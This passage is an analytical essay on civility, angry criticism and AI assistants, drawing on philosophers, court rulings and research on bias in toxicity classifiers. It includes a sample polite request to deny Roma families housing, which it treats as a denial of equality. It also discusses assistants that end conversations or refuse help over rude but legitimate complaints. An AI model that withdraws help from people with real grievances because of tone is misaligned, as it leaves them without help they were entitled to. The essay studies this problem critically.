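In message D, the fourth test message, a user writes: "Could you kindly help me with a courteous letter asking the housing authority to turn away Roma families? They are not our equals and should not have the same right to a home." A rule that considered only tone would allow message D and might block message A.

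### Where the accounts conflict

None of these works is about AI assistants, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from each definition.

| Account | A: tenant and housing authority | B: author and the assistant's maker | C: repeated insults to the assistant | D: polite denial of rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun: displayed respect | Civil in the chat, uncivil if the insult goes into the letter | Uncivil if "you people" reaches the company's staff | Depends on whether software can be owed respect | Uncivil to Roma readers, unless local convention accepts the prejudice |
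| Rawls: public reasons | Outside the duty | Outside the duty | Outside the duty | A private request is outside the duty, but an official who adopted the argument would breach it |
| Bejan: bare minimum | Acceptable | Acceptable | Probably fails | Probably acceptable in manner |
| Papacharissi: democratic norm | Impolite but civil | Impolite but civil | Impolite but civil | Polite but uncivil |
| Rossini: tone and substance | Uncivil but tolerant | Uncivil but tolerant | Uncivil, with no group attacked | Civil but intolerant |

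The sharpest disagreement is over message D. Mere civility was a way for people to live beside neighbours whose beliefs they despised, so it can accommodate a lot of politely expressed contempt. By Papacharissi's and Rossini's standards, D is the worst of the four messages.

*Disaggregating Civility* (Bardon, Bonotti and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to settle such conflicts by ranking the kinds of civility. Recognising others as free and equal comes first, giving public reasons second and politeness last. Some opponents of slavery in the United States, for example, argued that it was contrary to God's law. That is not a public reason in Rawls's sense, but it served equality. Rudeness can also serve equality when people use it to protest against an injustice. Under this ranking, a rule that stopped A for its tone but helped with D would wrongly put politeness before equality.

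The ranking is persuasive for disputes among citizens, but it gives little guidance on insults to software, which don't deny any citizen's rights or threaten democratic institutions. A company that lets its assistant leave a conversation over such insults therefore can't claim to be defending democratic debate and needs another justification, such as the model's possible welfare.

### Why the law gives critics of the powerful more room

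The law in the United States and Europe distinguishes an insult to a minister from an insult to a neighbour, while most of these accounts treat the two much alike. The U.S. Supreme Court case *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) arose from a newspaper advertisement appealing for money to defend Martin Luther King. The advertisement described police action against civil rights demonstrators in Montgomery, Alabama, and got some facts wrong. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner who supervised the police, sued for libel although the advertisement did not name him, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000.

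The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that public officials cannot win damages for a false statement about their official conduct unless they prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false. The Court reasoned that critics who had to guarantee every fact would say less, even when they were right. It also accepted that public debate may include "vehement, caustic, and sometimes unpleasantly sharp attacks on government and public officials".

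The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in Lingens v. Austria (1986). Peter Michael Lingens, a Viennese journalist, had accused the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, of "the basest opportunism" for protecting a political ally who had served in the SS. Austrian courts convicted Lingens of defamation and fined him, partly because he could not prove the accusation. The European Court ruled unanimously that the conviction violated his freedom of expression, reasoning that value judgements, unlike facts, cannot be proved. It also held that the limits of acceptable criticism are wider for politicians than for private individuals, because politicians knowingly expose themselves to scrutiny. In Steel and Morris v. United Kingdom (2005), a case about a leaflet attacking McDonald's, the court said much the same of large public companies.

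The reasoning in these cases fits message B well. "Thieves" is a harsh value judgement that rests on a factual claim about the novels, and its target is a company with considerable influence over public life. The author might still want advice before publishing the word, since accusing a company of theft can lead to a libel claim. An assistant that gave this advice would be helping the author, as long as it left the decision to them.

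However, the rulings don't legally apply to a company's disengagement rule. Sullivan limits the power of American states to award damages, and Lingens limits what European governments may punish. Neither requires a private company to let its software continue a conversation or gives anyone a right to receive help with a letter. A company that claims to support open debate can adopt the courts' reasoning voluntarily. But constitutional or human rights law may directly bind a public authority that runs its own chatbot.

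### A working test of legitimate criticism

The accounts and the case law together support using the definition of legitimate criticism as a working test. The message must concern somebody's conduct, make no threat and deny nobody equal standing. The critic does not have to be polite, calm or fair. The critic does not have to be right either, because an assistant usually can't check the facts, and a rule that demanded proof would deter even true criticism, as the judges in Sullivan feared.

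Rossini's distinction between tone and substance suggests applying the test by deleting the rude words and reading what remains. Message A without "bastards" is a complaint about five weeks without heat, and message B without "thieves" is an objection to how a company obtained its training data. Message D has no rude words to delete, so its denial of equal rights remains. In message C almost nothing remains, unless earlier messages contain the complaint that led to the insults.

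A message that fails the test does not necessarily justify ending the conversation. An assistant can respond to D by declining to write the letter, explaining why and remaining available for other requests. A threat may be a reason to keep talking, especially if the user seems to be in danger.

Threats are hard to identify because angry people exaggerate. "If the heating isn't on by Friday, I'm going to the papers and then to court" only announces lawful steps, and good complaint letters often include such a sentence. "I know where the director lives, and he'll be sorry" is a threat, even though it contains no rude words. "I could strangle whoever runs that place" is probably neither a plan nor a warning. When the meaning is unclear, the assistant can ask, and the tenant only has to send one more message. If the assistant closes the chat on a guess, the tenant's complaint could be lost.

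Slurs present a different problem, because a single message can both deny someone equal standing and raise a real grievance. Suppose a tenant uses an ethnic slur for the housing officer who ignored five calls about the heating. Only the slur fails the test. The assistant can refuse to repeat it and still help with the complaint, whereas a rule that ended the chat would suppress both. Tenants may also quote a slur that an official used against them, which is evidence of misconduct, and removing it would weaken the complaint.

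An insult to a junior official is the hardest case, because the argument for extra latitude depends on the target's power and a receptionist has little. The judges in Sullivan left open how far down the ranks of government their rule extends. In Janowski v. Poland (1999), the European Court found that Poland did not violate a journalist's freedom of expression by convicting him for calling two municipal guards "oafs" and "dumb" in a public square after they ordered street vendors to leave. The court said that civil servants do not expose themselves to scrutiny to the same extent as politicians.

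The test still protects criticism of what a junior official did. "The woman at the desk lost my form three times and she's useless" is rude, but it concerns her conduct, and a lost form can leave someone without a home. The test doesn't protect a remark about her weight, because that has nothing to do with her conduct. The assistant can also consider who will read the words. The official won't see the tenant's private chat, but she may open the complaint letter, so the assistant might suggest directing the complaint at the authority, which is responsible for how it handles forms. If the tenant wants to send her thirty insulting messages, the assistant can refuse to write them and still help with the complaint.

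## The case for angry criticism and the replies to it

A company could accept that rude complaints are legitimate and still ask users to make them politely, on the assumption that politeness costs little. Several activists and political theorists have argued that it costs some people a great deal, and that rules about civility therefore favour whoever already holds power. Put together, their arguments rest on four premises:

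- People with power can ignore calm complaints, so their critics sometimes have to apply pressure.
- Listeners are quicker to call less powerful people uncivil.
- Powerful people have other ways to get what they want, so they lose less when a rule excludes angry speech.
- Anger at a real wrong has some value of its own, so critics lose something by hiding it even when hiding it works.

### Pressure when calm requests fail

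In *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) answered eight clergymen who had called the civil rights demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama, "unwise and untimely". He wrote that Black leaders had tried to negotiate over segregation and the city's officials had refused. In September 1962 local merchants promised to take down humiliating racial signs, and the movement suspended its demonstrations in return. A few signs came down, but only briefly. The campaigners planned protests and a boycott for the Easter shopping season, postponed them twice because of a mayoral election, and then went ahead. King wrote that he had heard the word "Wait" for years and that it had almost always meant "Never".

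The protests were meant to create enough tension to force negotiations on a community that had refused them. King denied that the demonstrators had caused the conflict, saying they only brought existing tension into the open. He almost concluded that white moderates were a greater obstacle than the Ku Klux Klan, because they preferred "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to a peace based on justice. Bing's reported instruction to leave when there was "tension" with the user produced a similar peace, because it ended the tense conversation without addressing whatever had upset the user.

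King's campaign gives little support to rudeness itself. He addressed the clergymen as men of "genuine good will". His protesters attended workshops on taking blows without retaliating, and he held that people who break an unjust law must do so openly and lovingly and accept the penalty. The clergymen were objecting to pressure, and once it began, King was called an extremist despite his courtesy.

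The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young asked whether critics should negotiate with powerful institutions at all. *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa* (Young, 2014), the Portuguese edition of her 2001 article "Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy", presents a dialogue between a deliberative democrat, who thinks citizens should settle disputes by exchanging reasons, and an activist, who distrusts this advice while power is unequal. Young suggests that when officials call the activist an extremist, the label can serve to dismiss any claim that questions something basic about existing institutions.

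The activist complains that powerful people often deliberate in private, and that opening their meetings to the public may not be enough. In the 1990s Oregon consulted the public widely about its health programme for people on low incomes, but most of those who took part were white, middle-class and healthy. The activist also complains that the agenda can be too restricted. In another of Young's examples, a district invites anti-poverty campaigners to join a council on welfare, and they decline because the council can decide where to put welfare offices but not how many there should be. Young thought deliberative democrats could answer the complaint about access by demanding more inclusive meetings, but that many of them had no satisfactory answer to the complaint about the agenda.

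Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defended deliberation against Young's activist and raised objections to activism. Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, asked what a theory designed for favourable conditions requires of people who don't live in them. He answered that they may use more forceful methods after trying persuasion in good faith, in proportion to how far the other side refuses it. This is close to the sequence King described. Drake (2007), in *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*, notes that Young herself concluded that democracy needs both deliberation and activism.

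An assistant that helps anyone who writes politely is formally open in the same way as Oregon's consultation. If some people find it much harder than others to stay polite after five weeks without heat, applying the same rule to everyone will give those people less access. But Young's activist relies on boycotts, marches and sit-ins. Young mentions that activists disagree about whether it is acceptable to be irritating and insulting, and she does not take a side.

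### Whom people call uncivil

The premise about unequal labelling comes mainly from the political theorist Linda Zerilli. In *Against Civility* (2014), she argued that Americans have regularly accused women, African Americans and other excluded groups of incivility merely for appearing in public and claiming their rights. In her view, the accusation was a way of "masking and managing disruptive demands to inclusion". Her history shows that people have used the charge against peaceful claims to equality, but it can't show how often the charge is unfair today.

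Edyvane (2019), in *Incivility as Dissent*, describes how demands for civility can work against people without power even when nobody plans it. These people speak and nobody listens, so they shout, and then others tell them to calm down if they want to be taken seriously. Edyvane draws on the sociologist Norbert Elias, who traced European manners to a long process that reduced violence and also reinforced social rank. People later forgot this history and came to see their manners as natural, so most people who tell others to stop being rude sincerely find them rude. For this reason, Edyvane rejects the idea of a "civility conspiracy". The employees who write an assistant's rules could be just as sincere, so a critic can object to the result without proving bad intentions.

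Edyvane's example is a British bill of 2013–14 that would have let courts issue orders against "conduct capable of causing nuisance and annoyance to any person". The earlier orders required proof beyond reasonable doubt of harassment, alarm or distress. The new ones would have required only proof that the conduct had more likely than not occurred. The journalist George Monbiot predicted that the authorities would use them against young people and "oddballs" but never against advertisers or opera-goers blocking the pavement. The House of Lords defeated the plan. A rule against being "unkind" to an assistant is similarly vague.

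Edyvane defines "incivility" more narrowly than rude expression, as the deliberate breaking of a society's norms of politeness by someone who accepts that the society may have such norms. In 2007 Ryan Florence, a young man from a Manchester housing estate, made gun signs behind the politician David Cameron during a photo opportunity. Florence later explained that politicians visited the area for publicity and did nothing for its residents. Edyvane regards the gesture as dissent, because it depended on a shared understanding of what counts as disrespect. He contrasts it with "anti-sociality", in which a person doesn't know the norms or feels above them.

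Edyvane is cautious about how much such gestures achieve. He cites the political scientist Diana Mutz, who found that people pay more attention to rudely expressed opinions and remember them better. She also found that rude exchanges on television reduce political trust and make opposing views seem less legitimate. Edyvane concludes that incivility usually changes policy only if it becomes famous or very widespread. Otherwise its value is mostly expressive. It can show solidarity, or preserve the protester's self-respect even if nobody is listening.

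Recent examples suggest that observers judge anger differently depending on who expresses it. Santa Clara University's *Civic Virtue Versus Servile Civility* recalls that a Trump administration spokesperson praised the "righteous anger" of Brett Kavanaugh, then a US Supreme Court nominee, and contrasted it with the "shrieking hysteria" of women who protested. A partisan would probably praise an ally's anger regardless of the ally's sex or power, so the example proves little about either. Controlled experiments are better evidence. The closest precedent to a moderated chat is an online comments board. Sindorf (2014), in *Symbolic violence in the online field*, analysed the comments that led to one board's closure and argued that civility requirements can be used to stifle dissent. Because the study covers one board, it can show that this is possible but not that it is common.

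### What anger is worth

The Black American poet and essayist Audre Lorde (1981) defended anger as a source of knowledge and energy in *The Uses of Anger*, a talk to a women's studies conference. She said that anger was her response to racism, and that fearing it had taught her nothing. She recalled a white woman who had asked her to say how she felt, but not too harshly, or the woman would be unable to hear her. Lorde wondered whether what kept the woman from hearing was Lorde's manner or the prospect that the woman's life might have to change. She said that anger "focused with precision" can serve progress, and that putting it into words helps women see their situation more clearly.

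Lorde defends anger partly for what it achieves, but the philosopher Amia Srinivasan defends some anger that achieves nothing. *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2017) begins with a 1965 debate between the novelist James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Baldwin described what Black Americans had suffered. Buckley agreed that the situation was "dastardly", but he asked what anyone should now do about it and warned that white people would fight back. Srinivasan calls this kind of reply the counterproductivity critique, the argument that victims of injustice should not get angry because their anger will only make things worse.

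She grants for the sake of argument that anger usually makes things worse, then asks whether it can still be apt, meaning that it fits a real wrong. Anger is apt only if there was an actual moral violation and the angry person knows about it, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. The consequences of anger don't affect whether it is apt. An unfaithful lover who says "don't be angry, it will just make me cheat more" may be predicting accurately, but his prediction doesn't show that the anger is unwarranted.

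Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. A person who knew about every injustice and always acted correctly, but felt nothing, would be missing something. Expressing anger is also a way of asking other people to recognise the wrong. Victims whose anger would backfire therefore have to choose between improving their situation and responding to it as it deserves. Srinivasan calls having to make this choice "affective injustice", a second injustice on top of the original one. She also argues that anyone who tells victims to calm down owes them an explanation of why prudence should always come first.

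One reply is that victims may feel angry as long as they don't act angry. Srinivasan answers that the two are hard to separate, since for many people a raised voice is part of being angry. Her answer is weaker for typed messages, which the writer can reread and edit before sending. But she also applies it to gifted speakers such as Baldwin, whose anger comes out directly as eloquence. She does not extend her defence of anger to violence, because she thinks wrongful violence is morally prohibited whatever its results.

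A company can't easily turn aptness into a rule. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, found Srinivasan persuasive but pointed out that judging whether anger fits a moral violation requires an independent theory of morality. The tenant's anger in message A is apt if the housing authority has a duty to provide heat, and few people would dispute that it does. The author's anger in message B is apt only if the company wronged novelists by training on their books, which is a fiercely contested claim. If an assistant tolerated only apt anger, the company would have to judge a complaint against itself.

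Philosophers disagree even about what makes anger apt. Fakhoury (2021), in *Oppositional Anger*, argues that anger can be apt even when a person's own reason for it differs from the fact that justifies it. If she is right, people can be aptly angry without being able to say accurately what they are angry about, and an assistant that asked for a good reason would turn some of them away. *Reframing Affective Injustice* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that anger may be natural, permissible and even useful, but that it is harder to show that anger can be apt, and that the counterproductivity critique contains some truth.

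### Limits that defenders of conflict accept

Lorde distinguished anger, which is aimed at change, from hatred, which is aimed at destruction. Myisha Cherry, an American philosopher, developed Lorde's idea in The Case for Rage (2021). Cherry classifies anger at racial injustice by its target, the action it prompts, its aim and the outlook behind it. "Rogue rage" is directed at anyone, responsible or not. "Wipe rage" is aimed at eliminating a group that the angry person has made a scapegoat. "Ressentiment rage" is aimed at revenge on everybody in the dominant group. People with "narcissistic rage" object to injustice mainly because it has happened to them. Cherry defends "Lordean rage", which is directed at people complicit in racism, is aimed at change and includes concern for other people's freedom.

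This classification doesn't depend on volume or vocabulary, so wipe rage can appear in a calm essay and someone with Lordean rage can swear. Cherry writes about racism, but her questions about target and aim also apply to the tenant, who wants the heating repaired and is angry at the body responsible for it.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe defends conflict more generally. She is a leading proponent of agonism, the view that open conflict between adversaries is a permanent and healthy part of democracy. In The Democratic Paradox (2000) she distinguishes an enemy, whom we try to destroy, from an adversary, whose ideas we fight but whose right to defend them we accept. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree, sometimes irreconcilably, about what these require. Mouffe thinks that if a democracy gives people no way to fight as adversaries, some will come to treat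 each other as enemies.

In *On the Political* (2005), however, Mouffe argues that a democracy cannot treat people who reject its basic institutions as legitimate adversaries. She sees deciding who falls outside this limit as a political act that should remain open to challenge. Messages A and B fall well within the limit, because both demand that a body behave differently and neither denies anyone's right to answer. Message D, the courteous request to keep Roma families out of public housing, attacks the equality that adversaries are supposed to share, so its politeness would not make it acceptable to Mouffe or Rossini.

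### Payback and meekness

Martha Nussbaum objects to anger itself. In Anger and Forgiveness (2016) she argues that ordinary anger includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer. The angry person may think this suffering will undo the harm, which is false, or may want to lower the wrongdoer's status, which Nussbaum finds morally suspect. She makes an exception for what she calls Transition-Anger, in which a person registers the outrage and turns at once to preventing a repetition, and she regards Martin Luther King Jr. as a model of it.

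Srinivasan replies that angry people often want recognition instead of revenge. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to understand the pain she caused, and would not be satisfied if the friend broke a leg. This seems true of many ordinary quarrels, and it undermines Nussbaum's claim that all anger other than Transition-Anger involves payback. In *Calm Down, You'll Make It Worse*, Roux (2025) goes further and calls the demand for Transition-Anger a paradigm case of affective injustice, because it requires victims to move on from apt anger as quickly as possible.

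In a 2012 article, Glen Pettigrove recommended meekness, a disposition to be slow to anger and free of resentment. Srinivasan reports that he cites psychological studies suggesting that anger distorts moral judgement on unrelated matters. For example, a person who is angry about work is more likely to kick the cat and to believe that the cat deserves it. Srinivasan accepts that anger may have this effect but says it has to be weighed against what anger reveals. Pettigrove's objection is serious for complaints, because an overstatement gives the other side something easy to refute.

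Nussbaum and Pettigrove advise people on how to feel and respond. Neither argument implies that a third party should stop helping someone who is angry. The tenant in message A is already turning from outrage to a remedy, as Nussbaum recommends. If anger clouds judgement, the tenant has a greater need for a calm helper who checks the dates and questions exaggerations. Pettigrove should therefore want the assistant to stay and make those corrections.

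### When the powerful are rude

Powerful people insult their critics too, and if rudeness helps weak people get attention, it seems to help presidents as well. Messina describes a popular story in which nastiness has replaced decorum in politics, in some cases especially among the powerful. When the American football player Colin Kaepernick knelt during the national anthem to protest against police brutality, President Trump called for team owners to fire players who did this, using the phrase "son of a bitch".

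Edyvane considers a more extreme case, in which a new member of the Bullingdon Club, a society for rich Oxford students, burns a £50 note in front of a homeless person. He thinks this is probably anti-sociality, because the student feels above the norms. But the student might be doing it for the thrill, or even as a clumsy protest against society's tolerance of homelessness. Whatever the motive, stopping it would do little damage to democracy, since the student has plenty of other ways to complain. Edyvane would still tolerate it for the sake of liberty unless it became harassment. He admits that some cases between the extremes are hard and that it is unclear who should decide them.

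Weaker people may also need civility for protection. Reiheld observes in *Asking Too Much?* that demands for civility seem an excellent idea when they restrain people who "might otherwise smash us", although the same demands bind everyone else. The Blog of the APA's *What Incivility Gets Us and What It Doesn't* (2019) argues that civility helps distribute attention, respect and status, and that opponents of oppression should therefore reclaim it. Both points count against abandoning civility altogether, but someone can accept them and still oppose letting a company enforce civility by withdrawing help.

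A rule that allowed only powerless people to be rude would be unworkable because an assistant usually can't verify who is writing. A landlord might type, "The whining nuisance in flat 6 has emailed about the boiler again. Write something to shut her up." The assistant can treat him as it treats the tenant in message A, by continuing the conversation and deciding separately what it is willing to write. It could draft a reply about the boiler and refuse to threaten her with eviction for complaining. The landlord gains little from this tolerance because he could pay an agent or a lawyer to write the letter, whereas the tenant in message A may have nobody else to ask.

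### What carries over to an assistant

All these authors were writing about conflicts between people. An assistant isn't a fellow citizen and can't give a critic political recognition. Edyvane suggests that even a furious response can be a kind of recognition, since Trump's outburst showed that he understood Kaepernick's gesture as a challenge from a member of the same society. But an assistant concedes nothing on the housing authority's behalf when it replies. Insulting the assistant also puts no pressure on the authority, whereas a boycott cost Birmingham's merchants money, so King's reasoning doesn't give anyone a claim to abuse software.

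In message A, however, the assistant is a helper, like an advice worker who types up the complaint. The tenant needs its help to apply pressure elsewhere. If the assistant ends the conversation because of the word "bastards", the authority never receives the complaint and never has to decide whether to ignore it. King's premise still holds in this form. The premise that powerful people have other options also holds, to the extent that the tenant has none. A tenant who can open another chat, use a rival product or visit a free advice centre loses much less than one with a deadline the next morning.

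Srinivasan's argument applies to AI assistants more easily than Edyvane's, because it doesn't depend on who makes anger counterproductive. She points out that anger often backfires because of how others choose to respond to it. A company that programs its assistant to withdraw from angry users has added another way for anger to backfire. The tenant must then choose between expressing apt anger and getting the complaint written. This is a mild case of affective injustice, since deleting one word would probably solve the problem, and Baldwin had no comparably easy remedy. It is more serious when the chatbot is the only way to reach the authority.

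Advice about tone does not force the same choice on the tenant, but an assistant that discussed the anger and neglected the heating would be doing what Buckley did. Lorde's question is also worth asking here, because the tenant's manner may not be why the authority has failed to listen.

The premise about who defines civility is stronger for message B than in ordinary life. No single group controls a society's manners, and persistent rule-breaking can change them. Edyvane gives the example of women who defended their rights in public when polite women were supposed to be quiet. But an assistant's maker can write the standard alone and revise it overnight, and critics who keep breaking it may only lose more conversations. The person who wrote B may have other outlets, such as a publisher or a professional association, so the risk in B comes mostly from the company's conflict of interest.

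Very little of the argument applies to message C, which criticises nobody with power. The assistant has no stake in the dispute, so it is neither an adversary nor an enemy in Mouffe's sense. People can also take part in politics without insulting software.

The exception, again, is a user whose insults began with a grievance. Suppose an employer replaced a call-centre worker with a chatbot, and she now calls an assistant stupid every evening. Her stated reason is a poor guide to what is wrong, but on Fakhoury's account her anger could still be apt. The assistant doesn't have to accept the insults indefinitely, but it has a reason to ask what happened before leaving, since her answer may be a complaint about the employer that it could help her write.

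## Who is scored as hostile by people and by toxicity classifiers

Zerilli's history can't show how often people unfairly hear incivility in the speech of less powerful groups. Experiments are better suited to measuring this, because researchers can show people similar expressions or identical sentences from different speakers and record their reactions. The results matter for disengagement rules because toxicity classifiers learn from human judgements. If the people who label the training data hear hostility in one group's ordinary speech, the classifier will probably score that speech as hostile too, and a rule that relies on its scores will end more of that group's conversations.

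### How people judge anger

In an early study by Amy Halberstadt and colleagues, announced by NC State University (2018), 40 trainee teachers identified the emotions in 20 faces of Black and White men and women. The trainees wrongly saw anger more often in the Black faces. They also judged misbehaviour by Black boys as more hostile than misbehaviour by White boys. In the team's larger study, published in 2020, 178 trainees looked at children's faces and wrongly saw anger more often in both Black girls and Black boys than in White children.

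*Masking our emotions* reported the opposite for adult faces. Its participants wrongly attributed anger to White actors more often than to Black ones, whether or not the actors wore medical masks. These participants were not trainee teachers, and they saw textbook expressions, whereas Halberstadt's team used subtler ones. The bias may therefore depend on who is judging and how ambiguous the expression is. Typed messages are often ambiguous because the reader can't hear a voice or see a face, but neither team tested text.

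*Expressing anger increases male jurors' influence but decreases female jurors' influence* (The Jury Expert, 2016) describes an experiment by Jessica Salerno and Liana Peter-Hagene that used written comments. Students read the evidence from a real trial of a man accused of killing his wife, chose a verdict, and then discussed it by computer with what they believed were five other jurors, whose comments were in fact scripted. Four of these jurors always agreed with the student and one held out. The holdout was called JasonS for half of the students and AliciaS for the other half. From the second of seven rounds, the holdout's arguments expressed anger ("Seriously, this just makes me angry…"), fear or no emotion, but were otherwise identical.

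The students rated their confidence in their verdict throughout. Their confidence did not change when the holdout was afraid or unemotional. It fell significantly when JasonS was angry, but rose when AliciaS was angry in the same words. Male and female jurors reacted alike. The researchers' analysis suggests that students took the man's anger as a sign of credibility and the woman's as a sign that she was emotional.

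In *Women and African Americans are less influential when they express anger*, Jay, Salerno and Peter-Hagene (2017) found that Black jurors also lost influence by getting angry. *Closing with Emotion*, a study of angry lawyers, cites some evidence that people penalise a woman's anger less if she explains its source. Complaints usually include that explanation, as when the tenant in message A mentions five weeks without heat in the same sentence as "bastards".

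The experiment is closer to a complaint chat than the studies of faces are, because the students saw only typed words and a username. But it measured persuasion among students who had no power to end the discussion. A general-purpose assistant also may not have a user's name, sex or race, although an institution's own complaint line often does, since it collects names and case numbers.

### Testimonial injustice and smothering

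The philosopher Miranda Fricker's term "testimonial injustice" fits what happened to AliciaS. In Epistemic Injustice (2007), she uses it for cases in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about the speaker's identity. In one of her examples, from the film The Talented Mr. Ripley, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her partner, and the partner's father dismisses her by contrasting female intuition with facts. Fricker thinks he wrongs Marge as a knower, a person capable of informing others, in addition to any practical harm he does by ignoring her.

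Fricker's account of testimonial injustice requires prejudice, so a hearer who makes an innocent mistake does not commit it. A single wrong flag from a classifier would not qualify either. A classifier has no beliefs about tenants and cannot be prejudiced in Fricker's sense, although the people who labelled its training data can be. The institution that uses the scores fits the role of hearer better. If it knows that the scores are less accurate for one group and still uses them to choose which complaints a person reads, it gives that group less of a hearing than the group deserves.

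The American philosopher Kristie Dotson (2011) describes how speakers adapt to such hearers by cutting their testimony down to what the audience has shown it can understand, which she calls testimonial smothering. It happens when the testimony is risky for the speaker and the audience has shown an inability to understand it that comes, or seems to come, from harmful ignorance. In a case Dotson discusses, a white stranger in a library asked Cassandra Byers Harvin, a Black woman, what she was working on. Harvin said she was researching how to raise Black sons in American society. The stranger asked how that differed from raising white sons, in a tone suggesting that Harvin was making something out of nothing. Harvin pretended to be short of time and left.

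Suppose the tenant in message A believes that the housing authority repairs white tenants' heating first. If an assistant had responded to an earlier message about race with a warning about tone, the tenant might leave the accusation out of the next message. The complaint would then seem calm and complete, and the authority would never learn that anything was missing. Some Black users already keep their experiences of racism off social media because they expect harassment or disbelief. Nobody has shown that an assistant's warnings have the same effect, but Dotson's conditions suggest looking for it among users whom an assistant has misread before.

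### How a toxicity classifier is built

A toxicity classifier condenses many human judgements into one score. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) built several with simple methods for a student project, *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, which makes their work a convenient example.

The first step is to collect a sample of messages. Reichert and colleagues used about 1.8 million comments, roughly 8% of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a platform that once hosted discussions for news sites. Because abuse is fairly rare, some other teams have collected messages by searching for offensive words. The sample determines which harmless uses of a word the classifier learns from. If it contains few messages from tenants swearing about their landlords, for example, the classifier learns little about that kind of complaint.

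Annotators then label the sample. On Civil Comments, "toxic" meant rude or unreasonable enough to make someone somewhat likely to leave the platform. Yue and Vance (2026) note in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that raters saw each comment without the one it answered, and most comments had four raters. Each comment's label was the share of raters who called it toxic or very toxic, and Reichert and colleagues counted a share of 0.5 or more as toxic. With four raters, message A would have entered the training data as toxic if two had called it toxic over the word "bastards", but as harmless if only one had.

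In logistic regression, one of the methods the students used, every word has a weight, and rare words count for more. The program adds the weights of the words in a message to a fixed starting value, then converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). During training, it adjusts the weights until the scores match the raters' labels as closely as possible. Suppose the starting value is −3, "bastards" contributes 4, and the other words in message A contribute nothing. Then z is 1 and the score is 0.73. Without "bastards", the score would be 0.05. Larger neural networks also take word order and context into account, but they are trained on the same kind of labels.

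The resulting score is easy to misread. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined Perspective, a free and widely used classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. According to its documentation, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset, the odds there would be 4 to 1. On a site where 8% of comments are toxic, the same evidence would give odds of about 0.35 to 1, or a 26% chance. A manager who sees "0.8" beside a complaint could easily assume an 80% chance that it is toxic, and could also take the score as a measure of how severe the abuse is, which it is not.

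Finally, the product needs a threshold. Message A's invented score of 0.73 would trigger a rule with a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.8. Ghimire (2025) argues in *How AI Fails* that this apparently neutral setting does more harm than the biased score itself, because it turns the score into a decision about a person.

Hartmann and colleagues found problems at several of these steps in Perspective. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let annotators apply the label to comments that met only one of these two conditions. A rude complaint that drove nobody away could therefore count as toxic. The classifier processed only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would have scored a long complaint on its opening, where people often vent before they give details such as dates.

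### Identity terms, dialect and annotators

The best-known findings on classifier bias date from 2018 to 2022. Developers have since replaced many of the systems, so the numbers are out of date, but the studies are still useful because they traced errors to particular steps.

Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw (2018) trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and found that it gave a toxic score to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced the error to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. To measure the problem, the researchers inserted 51 identity terms into the same sentence templates, so that any difference in error rates would come from the terms. This produced about 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic.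 Retraining the classifier with extra harmless text containing the affected words, taken from Wikipedia articles, reduced the gaps in false positive rates by more than a quarter with little change in overall accuracy.

Reichert and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Civil Comments data. Of the comments that mentioned an identity such as "Muslim" or "bisexual", 15% were toxic, compared with 7% of the others. Their classifiers flagged harmless comments that mentioned identities two to three times as often as other harmless comments. They then balanced the training data so that toxic and harmless comments, with and without identity terms, appeared equally often. After this change, logistic regression's false positive rate rose from 3% to 10% for comments that mentioned identities, and from 1% to 6% for the others. The ratio between the two rates fell, so a developer who reported only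 that ratio could present the classifier as fairer even though it flagged far more harmless comments in both groups.

Errors on identity terms matter to critics because an accusation of discrimination has to name the group. For example, a tenant can't say that the authority ignores its disabled tenants without using the word "disabled".

Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019) studied how hate speech datasets and classifiers treat African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. They estimated from each tweet's wording how likely it was to be in this dialect, and compared the estimates with the labels in widely used datasets. Tweets in the dialect were more likely to be labelled offensive, and classifiers trained on the data learned the association. One classifier wrongly labelled about 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American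 English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the variety associated with white speakers. On other tweets, the classifiers were up to twice as likely to label the dialect offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) also cites a separate 2019 study that found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

Sap's team then ran an experiment on annotators. Some saw only a tweet, some also learned its likely dialect, and others were asked to think about the author's likely race. The last two groups were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive. Part of the bias therefore seems to arise when people read a dialect without recognising it, and better instructions can reduce it. But the experiment had no independent standard for which tweets were offensive, so it can't rule out that some annotators became too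 lenient.

In a later study, Sap and colleagues (2022) asked 641 people to rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to see anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to see African American English as toxic. Hiring more raters from the same population would make the average rating more stable but would not remove this bias. A company that uses a classifier therefore adopts, to some extent, the judgments of the people who labelled its data.

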